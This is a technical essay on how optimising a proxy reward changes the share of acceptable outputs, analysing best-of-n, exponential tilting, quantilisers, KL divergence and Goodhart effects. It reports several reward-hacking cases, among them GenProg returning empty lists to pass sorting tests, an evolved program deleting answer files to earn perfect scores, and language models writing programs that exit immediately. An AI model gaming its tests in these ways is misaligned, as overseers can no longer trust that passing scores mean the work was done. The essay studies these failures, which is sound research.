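# How optimising a fixed proxy reward changes the share of acceptable outputs

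## Intent, proxy and the share of acceptable outputs

A proxy reward is a number used in place of something harder to measure. Engineers use one when checking outputs directly would take too much time or money. For example, they use the number of tests passed to judge whether a program is correct, or a predicted human rating to judge whether an answer is helpful. An optimiser then searches, selects or trains for outputs that score highly, and some fraction of these also do what the person wanted. Optimising harder for the same proxy can raise that fraction, leave it unchanged or reduce it to zero, depending on how well the score matches the person's intent among the highest-scoring outputs.

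Someone who wants a program that sorts lists might score each candidate by the number of tests it passes, where a program passes a test if its output is in order. A program that sorts correctly passes every test, but so does one that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has nothing out of order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports this result from MIT Lincoln Labs, where researchers tried out GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolving variants of them. When they gave it a buggy sorting program, GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list.

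Invented figures make the case easier to reason about. Suppose there are ten tests and four kinds of program:

| Kind of program | Probability before optimisation | Tests passed | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts every list | 0.02 | 10 | yes |
| Always returns an empty list | 0.01 | 10 | no |
| Sorts some lists | 0.17 | 6 | no |
| Leaves most lists out of order | 0.80 | 1 | no |

The output space is the set of all programs the system could write. The table gives the base distribution, P, which is the probability of each output before optimisation. The intended set, A, contains the outputs that do what the person wanted, here only the programs that sort every list. The proxy score, s, is the number of tests a program passes. An experimenter may also keep a gold reward, a trusted measure of success that the optimiser never uses; here it could be 1 for programs in A and 0 for all others.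 Optimisation replaces P with a new distribution, Q. The acceptable share, Q(A), is the probability that an output drawn from Q is in A, which is the sum of Q(x) over all x in A.

Before optimisation, the acceptable share is 2%. If the optimiser keeps only programs that pass all ten tests, the share rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01), or two thirds. Further optimisation doesn't change it, because the remaining programs all have the same score. The acceptance rate at a score, η(s), is the fraction of base outputs with score s that are acceptable, so η(10) is two thirds and η(6) and η(1) are zero. If the proxy also gives one point for finishing within a time so short that only the empty-list program can meet it, only that program scores 11. Then η(11) is zero, and enough optimisation pressure reduces the acceptable share to zero, even though the intent and the base distribution have not changed.

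*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a similar result for two Qwen3 language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained to write programs. One reward was for passing all tests and the other was for running in under 3 milliseconds, a limit that no correct program in the paper's pool could meet. Under training methods that treated the two rewards alike, the models ended up writing programs that exit immediately. Pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts passes the tests, fell to between 0.00 and 0.12. A single attempt succeeds no more often than four, so the share of acceptable outputs was also at most 0.12.

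Older work on program repair offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) cites a finding that almost all repairs by GenProg and two other test-driven tools, AE and RSRepair, were incorrect. This implies that the acceptable share was very low after optimisation. But the finding doesn't include the share among random patches beforehand, which may have been lower still, so it cannot show whether optimisation raised or lowered the share.

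### Numbers that resemble the share

Most experiments don't report the acceptable share. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an explainer on optimising proxies, uses the same elements (a base distribution, a proxy, a true objective and an optimised distribution) but measures success by the average of the true objective. When gold reward is 1 or 0, as for the sorting programs, that average equals the acceptable share. With partial credit, the two can differ. Suppose only fully correct outputs are acceptable, and a system gets everything right on 20% of its attempts and nothing right on the rest. Its acceptable share is 20% and its average gold reward is 0.20. If optimisation then makes every output half right, the average rises to 0.50 but the acceptable share falls to zero.

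Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give partial credit of this kind. They score small integer programs by the fraction of eight input–output pairs that each program reproduces, and unselected programs average 0.079. That average could mean that 7.9% of programs match all eight pairs and the rest match none, or that about 63% match exactly one pair and the rest match none. The share of fully correct programs can't exceed the average, because each fully correct program scores 1. But the average sets no lower limit above zero on that share unless it exceeds 7/8, because a program can match seven pairs and still be wrong.

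Reddy and Karmakar also use a relative score, Soundness-under-Pressure (Snd@N), which divides the average gold reward from selecting among N candidates with the proxy by the average from selecting with an exact check. Snd@N can fall even as the selected programs improve, if they improve more slowly than they would with an exact check. With the stronger of two learned scorers, average gold reward rose from 0.056 to 0.357 as N grew to 4,096, while Snd@N dropped from 0.94 to 0.59.

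The share of outputs that are acceptable can differ from the share of distinct outputs that are acceptable. Suppose a system writes ten different programs equally often, and five of them sort correctly. Both shares are 50%. After optimisation, the system writes one correct program 91% of the time and nine different wrong ones 1% of the time each. The share of acceptable outputs rises to 91%, but the share of distinct programs that are acceptable falls to 10%. Someone who runs the system once cares about the 91%, while someone collecting varied solutions may care more about the 10%.

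None of these figures measures how bad the failures are. If 20% of a system's programs leave lists unsorted, and harder optimisation cuts failures to 5%, all of which delete files, the acceptable share rises from 80% to 95%. But if an unsorted list counts as a loss of 1 and deleted files as a loss of 100, the average loss also rises, from 0.2 to 5. File deletion has happened in another GenProg experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, where one evolved program deleted the files holding the correct answers, and the test function then gave perfect scores to it and all its peers. Reddy and Karmakar count hacks as "severe" when a language-model judge scored the program at 0.8 or more but it earned 0.2 or less when run. Ordinary sampling produced such programs on 13% of the problems they classed as informative. However, their threshold measures how far the judge's score was too high, and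 even a large error may do little harm.

### How hard the optimiser pushes

Optimisation pressure is how far an optimiser moves outputs towards high proxy scores. Researchers measure it in several units that do not convert well into one another.

The simplest measure of optimisation strength is n in best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. This measures effort, and extra effort may have little effect. In the sorting example, a hundred draws include at least one program with full marks 95% of the time, so going from a hundred draws to a thousand achieves very little. Exponential tilting instead uses a strength parameter. It multiplies each output's probability by e to the power of strength times score, then rescales. The strength depends on the units of the score, so if every score is multiplied by ten, a tenth of the strength gives the same distribution.

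Training and search steps are easy to count but hard to interpret as a measure of optimisation pressure. Reddy and Karmakar ran a search program against a fixed learned scorer for 250 steps, and it reached the top score within about 15. The other 235 steps added almost no pressure. Reddy and Karmakar also trained a language model for 400 steps under several reward signals, holding everything else the same. The model's final KL divergence from its starting point was 1.35 with a fixed reward and 0.096 with a reward they kept correcting.

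KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from P. It is the average, over outputs drawn from Q, of the logarithm of Q(x)/P(x), and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. OpenAI gives the example of a system that draws outputs until one lands in a chosen set, where the KL divergence equals the negative logarithm of that set's base probability. Programs with full marks have base probability 0.03 in the sorting example, so drawing until one turns up gives a KL divergence of about 3.5 nats. For best-of-n, the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, and reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000. That calculation assumes no ties in the score. When many outputs share the top score, the divergence stops growing, and in the sorting example it never exceeds 3.5 nats, however large n is.

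KL divergence has the advantage of applying to both selection and training, but OpenAI warns that "not all nats are equal", since best-of-n uses them more efficiently than reinforcement learning at small divergences. One reason to expect such differences is that KL counts every kind of movement away from P, including changes that don't raise the score, such as naming variables differently.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's older proposal, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, depends on a ranking of outcomes. It takes the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, then computes the base-2 logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal. An outcome in the top quarter scores 2 bits, and one in the top millionth scores about 20. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later post comparing several such proposals, weights outcomes by a default distribution instead of counting each once.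 The base distribution P can serve as that default. Returning an empty list then scores 5.1 bits if programs are ranked by tests passed, but zero if they are ranked only as acceptable or unacceptable, because every program ranks at least as high as an unacceptable one. Anyone reporting pressure in bits therefore has to specify the ranking.

A ranking also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the second best of three outcomes gets the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The post tries to fix this by measuring value upwards from the worst outcome, but finds that adding a sufficiently bad outcome with zero probability can make the result arbitrarily small. It does not arrive at a satisfactory measure. Commenters raised the more basic worry that choosing the right default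 distribution is most of the problem. I think that worry has less force here, since P is whatever the system produced before optimisation.

### Goodhart's law

This failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote of monetary policy that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four kinds. In the regressional kind, the score is the goal plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects favourable noise. In the extremal kind, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) classes its own case as extremal, because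 models that write statistical programs inflate the reported fit to the data with constructions that no longer define a proper probability density. In the causal kind, an intervention breaks the link between score and goal, as when the evolved program deleted the answer files. In the adversarial kind, another agent with different goals causes the collapse.

Goodhart's law alone does not predict that the share of acceptable outputs will fall. In Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional model, states selected for a high score still have a higher expected goal value than unselected ones, though the goal value increases less than the score.

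### Why a complete list helps

Measuring the acceptable share requires a way to decide which outputs are acceptable, and for most tasks that means a second judge, which also makes errors. Suppose the true share is 2% and the judge misclassifies 5% of acceptable outputs and 5% of unacceptable ones. The measured share will be 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.8%, more than three times the true share. A researcher could correct for a constant error rate, but optimisation changes which outputs are judged, so the error rate can change too. In one of the training runs by Reddy and Karmakar, a language model's estimates of test results missed the real results by 0.32 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average miss ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 during the run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the best-known study of the subject, also uses a reward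 model in place of human raters as its "gold-standard".

No second judge is needed when a computer can list the intended set or check membership in it exactly. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2025) reports a search on an ordinary notebook computer that enumerated every correct sorting kernel (a short routine that sorts a fixed number of values) for one small array length. Given that list and a base distribution, the acceptable share under any optimiser with known output probabilities is the sum of the probabilities it assigns to the listed kernels.

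Listing every possible output quickly becomes impractical as tasks grow. For longer arrays, Ullrich and Hack sample the space of solutions. Reddy and Karmakar's smaller program space has about 46,000 programs, few enough for a laptop to run through, but their larger one has about ten billion. An exact check of whether an output is acceptable still helps at that size, because a share estimated from random draws then has only sampling error. For example, a share of 20% estimated from 1,000 independent draws has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

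Sometimes a short test suite is an exact check. A comparator network, which is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps, sorts every input sequence if it sorts every sequence of zeros and ones, so eight tests are enough to verify a network with three inputs. This guarantee depends on the restricted output space, since a comparator network can only rearrange its inputs and cannot, for example, return an empty list. A general program that passes the same eight tests may still fail on other inputs.

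Claims that a search was complete also need checking. AlphaDev is a reinforcement-learning system that searches for fast sorting routines. Its developers published a 17-instruction program for sorting three numbers and stated that no shorter one existed. They had enumerated roughly 10³² programs over more than three days, using heuristics to prune the search. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) then presented two shorter programs.

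## How choosing by score changes the share

In the sorting example, correct programs and exploits tied for the top score, so the acceptable share rose to two thirds and stayed there. The share changes differently when exploits score higher than correct programs. Suppose a system is equally likely to write any of 10,000 programs. Of these, 9,000 are wrong and score 0, 900 do what the person wanted and score 1, and 100 exploit a flaw in the scoring and score 2.

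Best-of-n returns an intended program when at least one of the n draws is intended and none is an exploit. The chance that n draws include no exploit is 0.99^n, and the chance that all n are wrong is 0.90^n. The acceptable share is therefore 0.99^n − 0.90^n.

| Draws (n) | Wrong | Intended | Exploit | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 35% | 56% | 10% | 0.75 |
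| 25 | 7% | 71% | 22% | 1.15 |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 63% | 1.63 |
| 500 | 0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 1.99 |

The share of acceptable outputs peaks near n = 25 draws, and from 240 draws onwards it is lower than for a single draw. The average proxy score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the score would miss the decline.

### Best-of-n as an average over ranks

The same reasoning works for any score. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that a fresh base draw scores lower. If draws never tie, the ranks of base draws spread evenly over that interval. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n, and differentiating gives the density n·u^(n−1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the best-of-n distribution from uniform ranks in this way. With η(u) as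 the acceptance rate at rank u, the acceptable share is

Q(A) = ∫₀¹ η(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

This is an average of η that gives more weight to high ranks as n grows. With one draw, all ranks count equally. With ten, half the weight falls on the top 7% of ranks. With a hundred, half falls on the top 0.7%, so the proxy's accuracy on ordinary outputs has little effect on the share.

The formula still holds when outputs tie, provided the system breaks ties at random. A group of tied outputs covers a range of ranks as wide as its base probability, and η is constant over that range. The 900 intended programs occupy ranks 0.90 to 0.99, and integrating n·u^(n−1) between those limits again gives 0.99^n − 0.90^n. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general version for scores sorted into bins. The chance that the winner is correct is the sum, over all bins, of the chance that the winner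 comes from a bin times the fraction of that bin that is correct.

A researcher can estimate the acceptable share for each n up to N from one batch of N outputs, without running best-of-n separately each time. OpenAI describes an estimator that considers every subset of n outputs from the batch. The output ranked i-th from the bottom has the highest proxy score in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C counts combinations, and that fraction is its weight. If each output is labelled 1 for acceptable or 0 for unacceptable, the weighted average of the labels estimates the acceptable share. When n is close to N, a few top-ranked outputs carry almost all the weight, so the estimate is noisiest where optimisation is strongest.

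The rank density also gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution. The likelihood ratio at rank u is n·u^(n−1), and averaging its logarithm over best-of-n draws gives log n − (n−1)/n, because log u averages −1/n. This formula is exact only if draws never tie. With a finite set of outputs, some error is unavoidable even if every output has its own score, because the same output can be drawn twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is in general an upper bound, and find it nearly exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest output is far below 1.

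In the 10,000-program example, where ties are very common, the formula gives 2.26 nats at n = 25 and 5.22 at n = 500, but the true values are 1.96 and 4.55. A graph that uses the formula for its horizontal axis can therefore place results further from the base distribution than they are. The direction of the divergence also matters. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives n − 1 − log n as the bound on the reverse divergence, that of the base distribution from best-of-n. This bound is 20.8 nats at n = 25.

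### Tilting and the covariance rule

Exponential tilting uses the size of each score as well as its rank, because at strength β it makes the probability of output x proportional to P(x)·e^(βs(x)). Let a be 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for any other, so that the acceptable share is the average of a. Differentiating that average with respect to β gives

d(share)/dβ = E[a·s] − E[a]·E[s] = Cov(a, s),

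with every average taken over the tilted distribution at that strength. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, uses the same identity to follow the probability of inputs on which human feedback is biased.

The covariance equals share × (1 − share) × (average score of acceptable outputs − average score of unacceptable outputs). The share therefore rises only while acceptable outputs score higher, on average, than unacceptable ones. Both averages shift as β grows, so a positive correlation between score and acceptability in the base distribution guarantees only that the first small increase in β raises the share.

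The 10,000 programs illustrate this. Before tilting, the correlation between score and acceptability is 0.82, high enough that the score would look like a good proxy in most fields. Intended programs score 1, and the rest average 0.02. Tilting raises the weight of exploits faster than that of intended programs, and at a strength of about 2.25, exploits become as common as wrong programs. Unacceptable programs then also average 1, so the covariance between score and acceptability is zero. The share of acceptable programs peaks there at 32% and falls with further tilting.

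That peak is less than half the 71% that best-of-n reaches with the same programs and scores. The difference comes from the spacing of the scores. If exploits scored 1.1 instead of 2, the ranking would not change, so every best-of-n figure would stay the same, but tilting would peak at about 82%.

Sampling from a tilted distribution is impractical when the output space is huge, because rescaling the probabilities requires a sum over every possible output. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a practical substitute called best-of-Poisson, which is best-of-n with n set to one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. They calculate that at the same average score, its KL divergence exceeds that of true tilting by at most 0.007 nats. This assumes uniformly distributed scores, which in practice means replacing scores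 with ranks. For the 10,000 programs, tilting by rank instead of raw score raises the peak share from 32% to about 70%.

The covariance rule describes a small change in strength. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar rule for the whole change from the base distribution to strength β. The change in any measure of success equals the covariance, under the base distribution, between that measure and e^(βs) divided by its base average. When the measure is a, this covariance is the change in the acceptable share. A researcher with labelled base samples could therefore forecast the share before training.

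In their tests, which forecast the average score, the estimates typically settled within a thousand samples per prompt, though more slowly at high strengths. Such a forecast can't account for exploits missing from the sample. If one base output in 10,000 is an exploit, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the forecast will show no decline.

### Scores that only pass or fail

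Many proxies have only two values, such as whether a program passes its tests. Someone who draws programs from the base distribution until one passes ends up with a random draw from the passing part of that distribution. The acceptable share is P(acceptable | pass), however many attempts that takes. If a test passes every program in the example that scores 1 or more, then 1,000 programs pass and 900 of them are intended, so the share is 90%.

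With a limit of N attempts, the system sometimes has nothing to submit. Iyengar counts that as a failure and derives the probability of submitting a correct answer as

(c/p) · (1 − (1 − p)^N),

where p is the chance that one attempt passes and c is the chance that it passes and is correct. This never falls as N grows, and it approaches the ceiling c/p. In the example it is 59% at ten attempts, 84% at 25 and 90% at a hundred, where best-of-100 manages only 37%. The pass mark discards the extra point that exploits earn, so extra attempts no longer favour them.

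A benchmark average can still mislead, because harder tasks take more attempts to produce a pass. Suppose there are two equally common tasks, and the system submits only answers that pass a test, which accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. A single attempt is correct half the time on the easy task and one time in a thousand on the hard one. With one attempt per task, 97% of submitted answers are correct, because almost all of them come from the easy task. With unlimited attempts, the system eventually submits an answer for every task, and only 54% of submitted answers are correct. Within each task, though, the share of submitted answers that are correct hasn't changed, and the fraction of all tasks solved has risen from 25% to 54%.

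A common way to handle a noisy test is to run it several times on each candidate and accept by majority vote, but this can lower the ceiling. Iyengar shows that it does so exactly when voting multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. Suppose half of all candidates are correct, and a single check accepts a correct one 90% of the time. Three in ten wrong candidates are plausible enough to pass a check 60% of the time, and the rest never pass. One check gives a ceiling of 83%. A majority vote over very many checks accepts all the correct candidates but also all the plausible wrong ones, so the ceiling drops to 77%. Iyengar reports that language-model judges met the condition for a lower ceiling on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but not on the science questions of GPQA.

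These results assume independent draws. Suppose instead that a search starts from a random program and, if the program fails the test, edits it until it passes. Suppose also that every wrong program is one edit away from an exploit and many edits away from any intended program. Then the 90% of searches that start from a wrong program all end at exploits. Only the 9% that start from an intended program produce acceptable results, so the acceptable share is 9%, compared with 90% from resampling with the same programs and test.

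Resampling keeps passing programs in their base proportions, while a search is more likely to find the ones that are easiest to reach. Best-of-n, tilting and quantilisers all keep the base proportions among outputs with the same score, so η is enough to predict their results. Training and evolutionary search of the kind GenProg uses may not keep them. A search will still do better than resampling if most failing programs are one small edit from a correct one.

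### Quantilisers

A quantiliser ranks outputs by score and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their base probability. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the worry behind it, which is that a maximiser told to win money on the stock market might accidentally crash the market because its objective doesn't penalise a crash.

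Restricting the draw to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any output by at most 1/q. A class of bad outputs with base probability b then has probability at most b/q, no matter how highly its members score. Exploits make up 1% of the example's programs, so a quantiliser that draws from the top 10% returns an exploit at most 10% of the time. It reaches that limit here because the top 10% consists of the 900 intended programs and the 100 exploits, so the share of acceptable outputs is 90%. If q is 1%, the limit is 100%, and every program drawn is an exploit.

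The same argument applies to the severity of harm, which the acceptable share doesn't measure. If harm is never negative, its average under the quantiliser is at most 1/q times its average under the base distribution. For example, if each exploit does 100 units of harm and other programs do none, the average harm is 1 in the base distribution and 10 in the top 10%.

The bound does not limit common failures. Unacceptable programs together have base probability 0.91, and dividing that by 0.1 gives a limit above 1, which rules nothing out. How many common failures remain depends on how well the score separates them from intended programs, and therefore on q. In the example, the share of acceptable programs is 45% at q = 20%, 90% at 10%, 80% at 5%, 50% at 2% and zero at 1%.

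*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, explains the appeal with the example of a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can be sure that any particular apple is good. It also raises the question of how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk, which seems to me the main practical difficulty. Someone who knew that exploits made up 1% of base outputs could set q sensibly, but could also use that knowledge to choose a good n for best-of-n.

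A bound of the same form holds for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q, because best-of-n can return an output from a class only if at least one of the n draws falls in that class. Best-of-10 returns an exploit 9.6% of the time, almost the same as the top-10% quantiliser. But only 56% of best-of-10 outputs are acceptable, because in 35% of cases all ten draws are wrong programs.

### The same divergence, different shares

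KL divergence is the usual measure for comparing optimisation pressure across methods, so the settings below give all three methods about the same divergence. Each setting moves the 10,000 programs about 2.3 nats from the base distribution.

| Method | Setting | Average score | Acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | top 10% | 1.10 | 90% |
| Best-of-n | n = 35 | 1.27 | 68% |
| Exponential tilting | strength 2.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

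Here the method with the highest average score has the lowest share of acceptable outputs, but this order doesn't always hold. At about 1.3 nats, best-of-14 has a share of 64%, while the quantiliser and tilting both have about 32%. Still, the figures show that a KL divergence and a proxy score don't determine the share of acceptable outputs, even with complete knowledge of the base distribution's scores.

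Tilting has the highest average score in the table because no distribution at the same KL divergence from the base can have a higher one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact expression for this limit. Let λ be the training penalty per nat of divergence, so the strength β is 1/λ. The gain in average score is λ times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. This follows because, under tilting, the logarithm of Q(x)/P(x) is s(x)/λ minus a constant. Adding the two divergences cancels the constant and leaves the gain divided by λ. Earlier work gave only an upper bound, proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, and that bound required an assumption about the tails of the reward distribution.

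In experiments on summarisation and on safe responses to harmful prompts, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found best-of-n close to the limit, with N as high as 10,000. Two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it, and they conclude that those algorithms have substantial room to improve. This is a fair conclusion about the score that the algorithms optimise, but it doesn't extend to acceptable outputs, because in the table tilting is exactly on the limit and has the worst share. When an algorithm falls short of the limit, some of its divergence may come from irrelevant changes, or it may be finding fewer exploits, and we can't tell which from its average score. If the score were acceptability itself, tilting would reach a share of about 99% at the same divergence of 2.3 nats.

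Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive the gold reward lost by tilting on a proxy instead of on the gold reward. The proxy's error, divided by λ, appears in an exponent, so they conclude that the loss grows with the error and with harder optimisation. That doesn't follow in general. A proxy equal to twice the gold reward has an error as large as the reward itself, but tilting on it is the same as tilting on the gold reward at double strength, which never yields less gold reward. The loss depends on where the errors fall, particularly on whether they make the proxy score bad outputs above good ones.

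### A theorem about where to stop

In the 10,000-program example, the acceptable share rises and then falls. According to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, as the optimiser's strength θ increases, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This average equals the acceptable share when acceptable outputs have a true reward of 1 and all others have 0. If the average rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold.

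The theorem has three conditions, here put in terms of ranks:

- The densities are "strictly totally positive of order 2" in strength and rank. In practice this means that the density at a higher strength, divided by the density at a lower one, increases strictly with rank.
- The derivative of the log density with respect to θ is continuous in rank and strictly increasing.
- The true reward is bounded and never negative.

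Best-of-n satisfies the conditions on the densities if we treat n as a continuous number. The ratio of the density for a larger n to the density for a smaller n is proportional to a positive power of u, and the derivative of the log density with respect to n is 1/n + log u.

The theorem supports a method for choosing when to stop, which Khalaf and colleagues call HedgeTune. It needs a one-off sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true rewards. The method converts the proxy scores to ranks and then searches for the n at which the average true reward stops changing, which is the solution of

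∫₀¹ η(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

For the 10,000 programs, the solution is 24.7, which rounds to 25. For methods that tilt by rank, the corresponding condition is zero covariance between true reward and rank, which agrees with the covariance rule.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the approach on 60,000 language-model responses to a single prompt. They deliberately introduced a flaw by making the true reward fall as the proxy rose among the top-scoring responses. When the flaw was confined to the top 5% of responses, a tuned "soft" best-of-n, which picks among the n draws at random with a preference for high scores, beat ordinary best-of-n by 10% in average true reward from about n = 50. This shows that tuning helps when a flaw of that shape exists. The experiment included only one reversal, so it doesn't test whether the curve can turn more than once.

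A constructed example with more layers turns twice. In rising order of score, let 90% of base outputs be bad, 9.9% good, 0.0999% bad and 0.0001% good. The acceptable share under best-of-n is

0.999^n − 0.90^n + 1 − 0.999999^n.

The share of acceptable outputs starts at 10%, reaches 90% at n = 25 and peaks at 95% near n = 45. It then falls to a low of 0.8% near n = 6,900, before rising to 1% at n = 10,000 and nearly 100% by n = 10 million. Best-of-n meets the conditions on the densities, and a reward of 1 or 0 is bounded and non-negative, so this example disproves the theorem as stated. Tilting fails in the same way. If the four layers score 0, 1, 2 and 3, the share is about 62% at strength 3.4, 38% at 5.7 and 99.9% at 13.8.

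In one step of their proof, Khalaf and colleagues misapply a result of Karlin's about integrals of the form ∫ h(u)·p_θ(u) du. The result limits how often such an integral can change sign as θ varies, given how often h changes sign, but it requires h to be the same for every θ. In their proof, h is the true reward multiplied by the derivative of the log density, which depends on θ.

A weaker result does hold for best-of-n. Integrating the share formula by parts gives its derivative with respect to n as

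∫₀¹ u^n · (−log u) dη(u).

Each rise in η therefore adds a positive term and each fall adds a negative one, and every term shrinks like u^n as n grows. By a version of Descartes' rule of signs, the sum of these terms can change sign no more often than the terms do when listed in order of u. So the share changes direction no more often than η does. In the 10,000-program example, η rises at rank 0.90 and falls at 0.99, so the share can change direction at most once. In the layered example, η rises, falls and rises again, so the share can change direction at most twice. The theorem of Khalaf and colleagues becomes correct for best-of-n if we add the condition that η changes direction at most once.

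Khalaf and colleagues' advice to stop at the first peak is still sensible in the layered example, because best-of-n does not beat that 95% again until n reaches about 2.9 million. But they also give a shortcut that predicts the shape of the whole curve from the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest ranks. If η sloped slightly upwards at both ends of the layered example, the shortcut would predict steady improvement. Someone who trusted it and kept increasing n would take the share from 95% to below 1%, and would need millions of draws to get back to 95%.

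## When the share rises, levels off or collapses

Under unlimited pressure on a finite output space, the acceptable share depends only on the outputs with the highest score. Let p be the base probability of all those top-scoring outputs together. Best-of-n returns one of them unless all n draws miss, and the chance of that, (1 − p)^n, goes to zero. Under tilting at strength β, the odds against a top-scoring output are at most

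((1 − p)/p) · e^(−βΔ),

where Δ is the gap between the highest score and the next highest, so these odds also go to zero. Both methods keep the base proportions among tied outputs. The share therefore tends to η(s_max), the acceptance rate at the highest score. For the sorting programs that is two thirds, and it becomes zero when the empty-list program alone has the highest score.

This limit depends only on the highest-scoring output. The share goes to zero if that output is unacceptable, even when the score ranks a million others correctly, and to 100% if it is acceptable, even when the score is wrong about almost all the others.

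Getting close to the limit can require very strong optimisation. If the top-scoring outputs have a base probability of one in a million and lead by one point, tilting gives them 99% of the probability at a strength of 18.4, but best-of-n needs 4.6 million draws. In larger output spaces, no feasible number of draws reaches the top-scoring outputs. The share of acceptable outputs then depends on how η varies across the scores the optimiser reaches.

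### Errors with thin and thick tails

The most favourable common model gives each output a true value V and a score S that are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. Call an output acceptable if V is more than c standard deviations above its mean. Among outputs that score s standard deviations above the mean, V averages ρs and has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), so

η(s) = Φ((ρs − c)/√(1 − ρ²)),

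where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If ρ is positive, η rises with s and tends to 1, and the share does the same.

The share can rise slowly when ρ is small. Tilting shifts the mean of V by ρβ without changing its spread and produces a KL divergence of β²/2, so the share is Φ(ρ√(2·KL) − c). If 1% of base outputs are acceptable, raising the share to 50% takes a KL divergence of 3.3 nats when ρ is 0.9, 10.8 nats when it is 0.5 and 271 nats when it is 0.1.

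Even in this model, the correlation between score and value vanishes among the selected outputs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves this for Gaussian goals and errors, and plots the expected goal, which rises steadily. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, the loss of correlation is a Goodhart effect, but the share of acceptable outputs still goes to 100%.

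The outcome changes if large errors are more common than in a Gaussian distribution. Suppose the score is U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V, and the optimiser draws from the outputs that score at least t. An output of value v scores at least t only if its error is at least t − v, so selection multiplies the base probability of each value v by P(X ≥ t − v). In the table below, 10% of outputs are acceptable and have V = 1, and the rest have V = 0. Every error distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correlation between score and acceptability is 0.51 in every column. The probability that the power-law error exceeds x is proportional to 1/x³.

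| Fraction of outputs kept | Share, Gaussian error | Share, exponential error | Share, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 45% | 63% |
| 1% | 96% | 45% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 45% | 16% |
| One in a million | over 99.9% | 45% | 10.5% |

To reach a threshold t, an acceptable output needs an error of at least t − 1, and any other output needs an error of at least t. The share of acceptable outputs above the threshold depends on how many times more likely the smaller error is. With Gaussian errors, this ratio grows without limit as t rises, so the share approaches 100%. With exponential errors, the ratio is e², or about 7.4, at every threshold above 1, so the share stays at about 45%. With power-law errors, the ratio is (t/(t − 1))³, which falls towards 1. The share peaks at 69%, when the optimiser keeps the top 14% of outputs, and then falls back towards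 10%. Someone who tested the three scores by keeping the top 10% of outputs would prefer the one with power-law errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive matching results for the expected goal when the goal is uniform between 0 and 1. The expected goal levels off under exponential errors, and under power-law errors it rises and then falls back to its unoptimised mean. They also suggest that selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, which means keeping about half of all candidates even at a correlation ρ of 0.9. That rule comes from an analysis of small errors and doesn't apply to large ones. At the table's correlation of 0.51, following it would mean not selecting at all, although keeping the top 14% raises the share from 10% to 69%.

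### Why heavy tails return the share to its base rate

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that average true value returns to its base level for a wide class of errors. They assume that the error X is independent of the true value V, and that V has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than X. They also assume that X is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high threshold. Power-law and log-normal errors are both subexponential.

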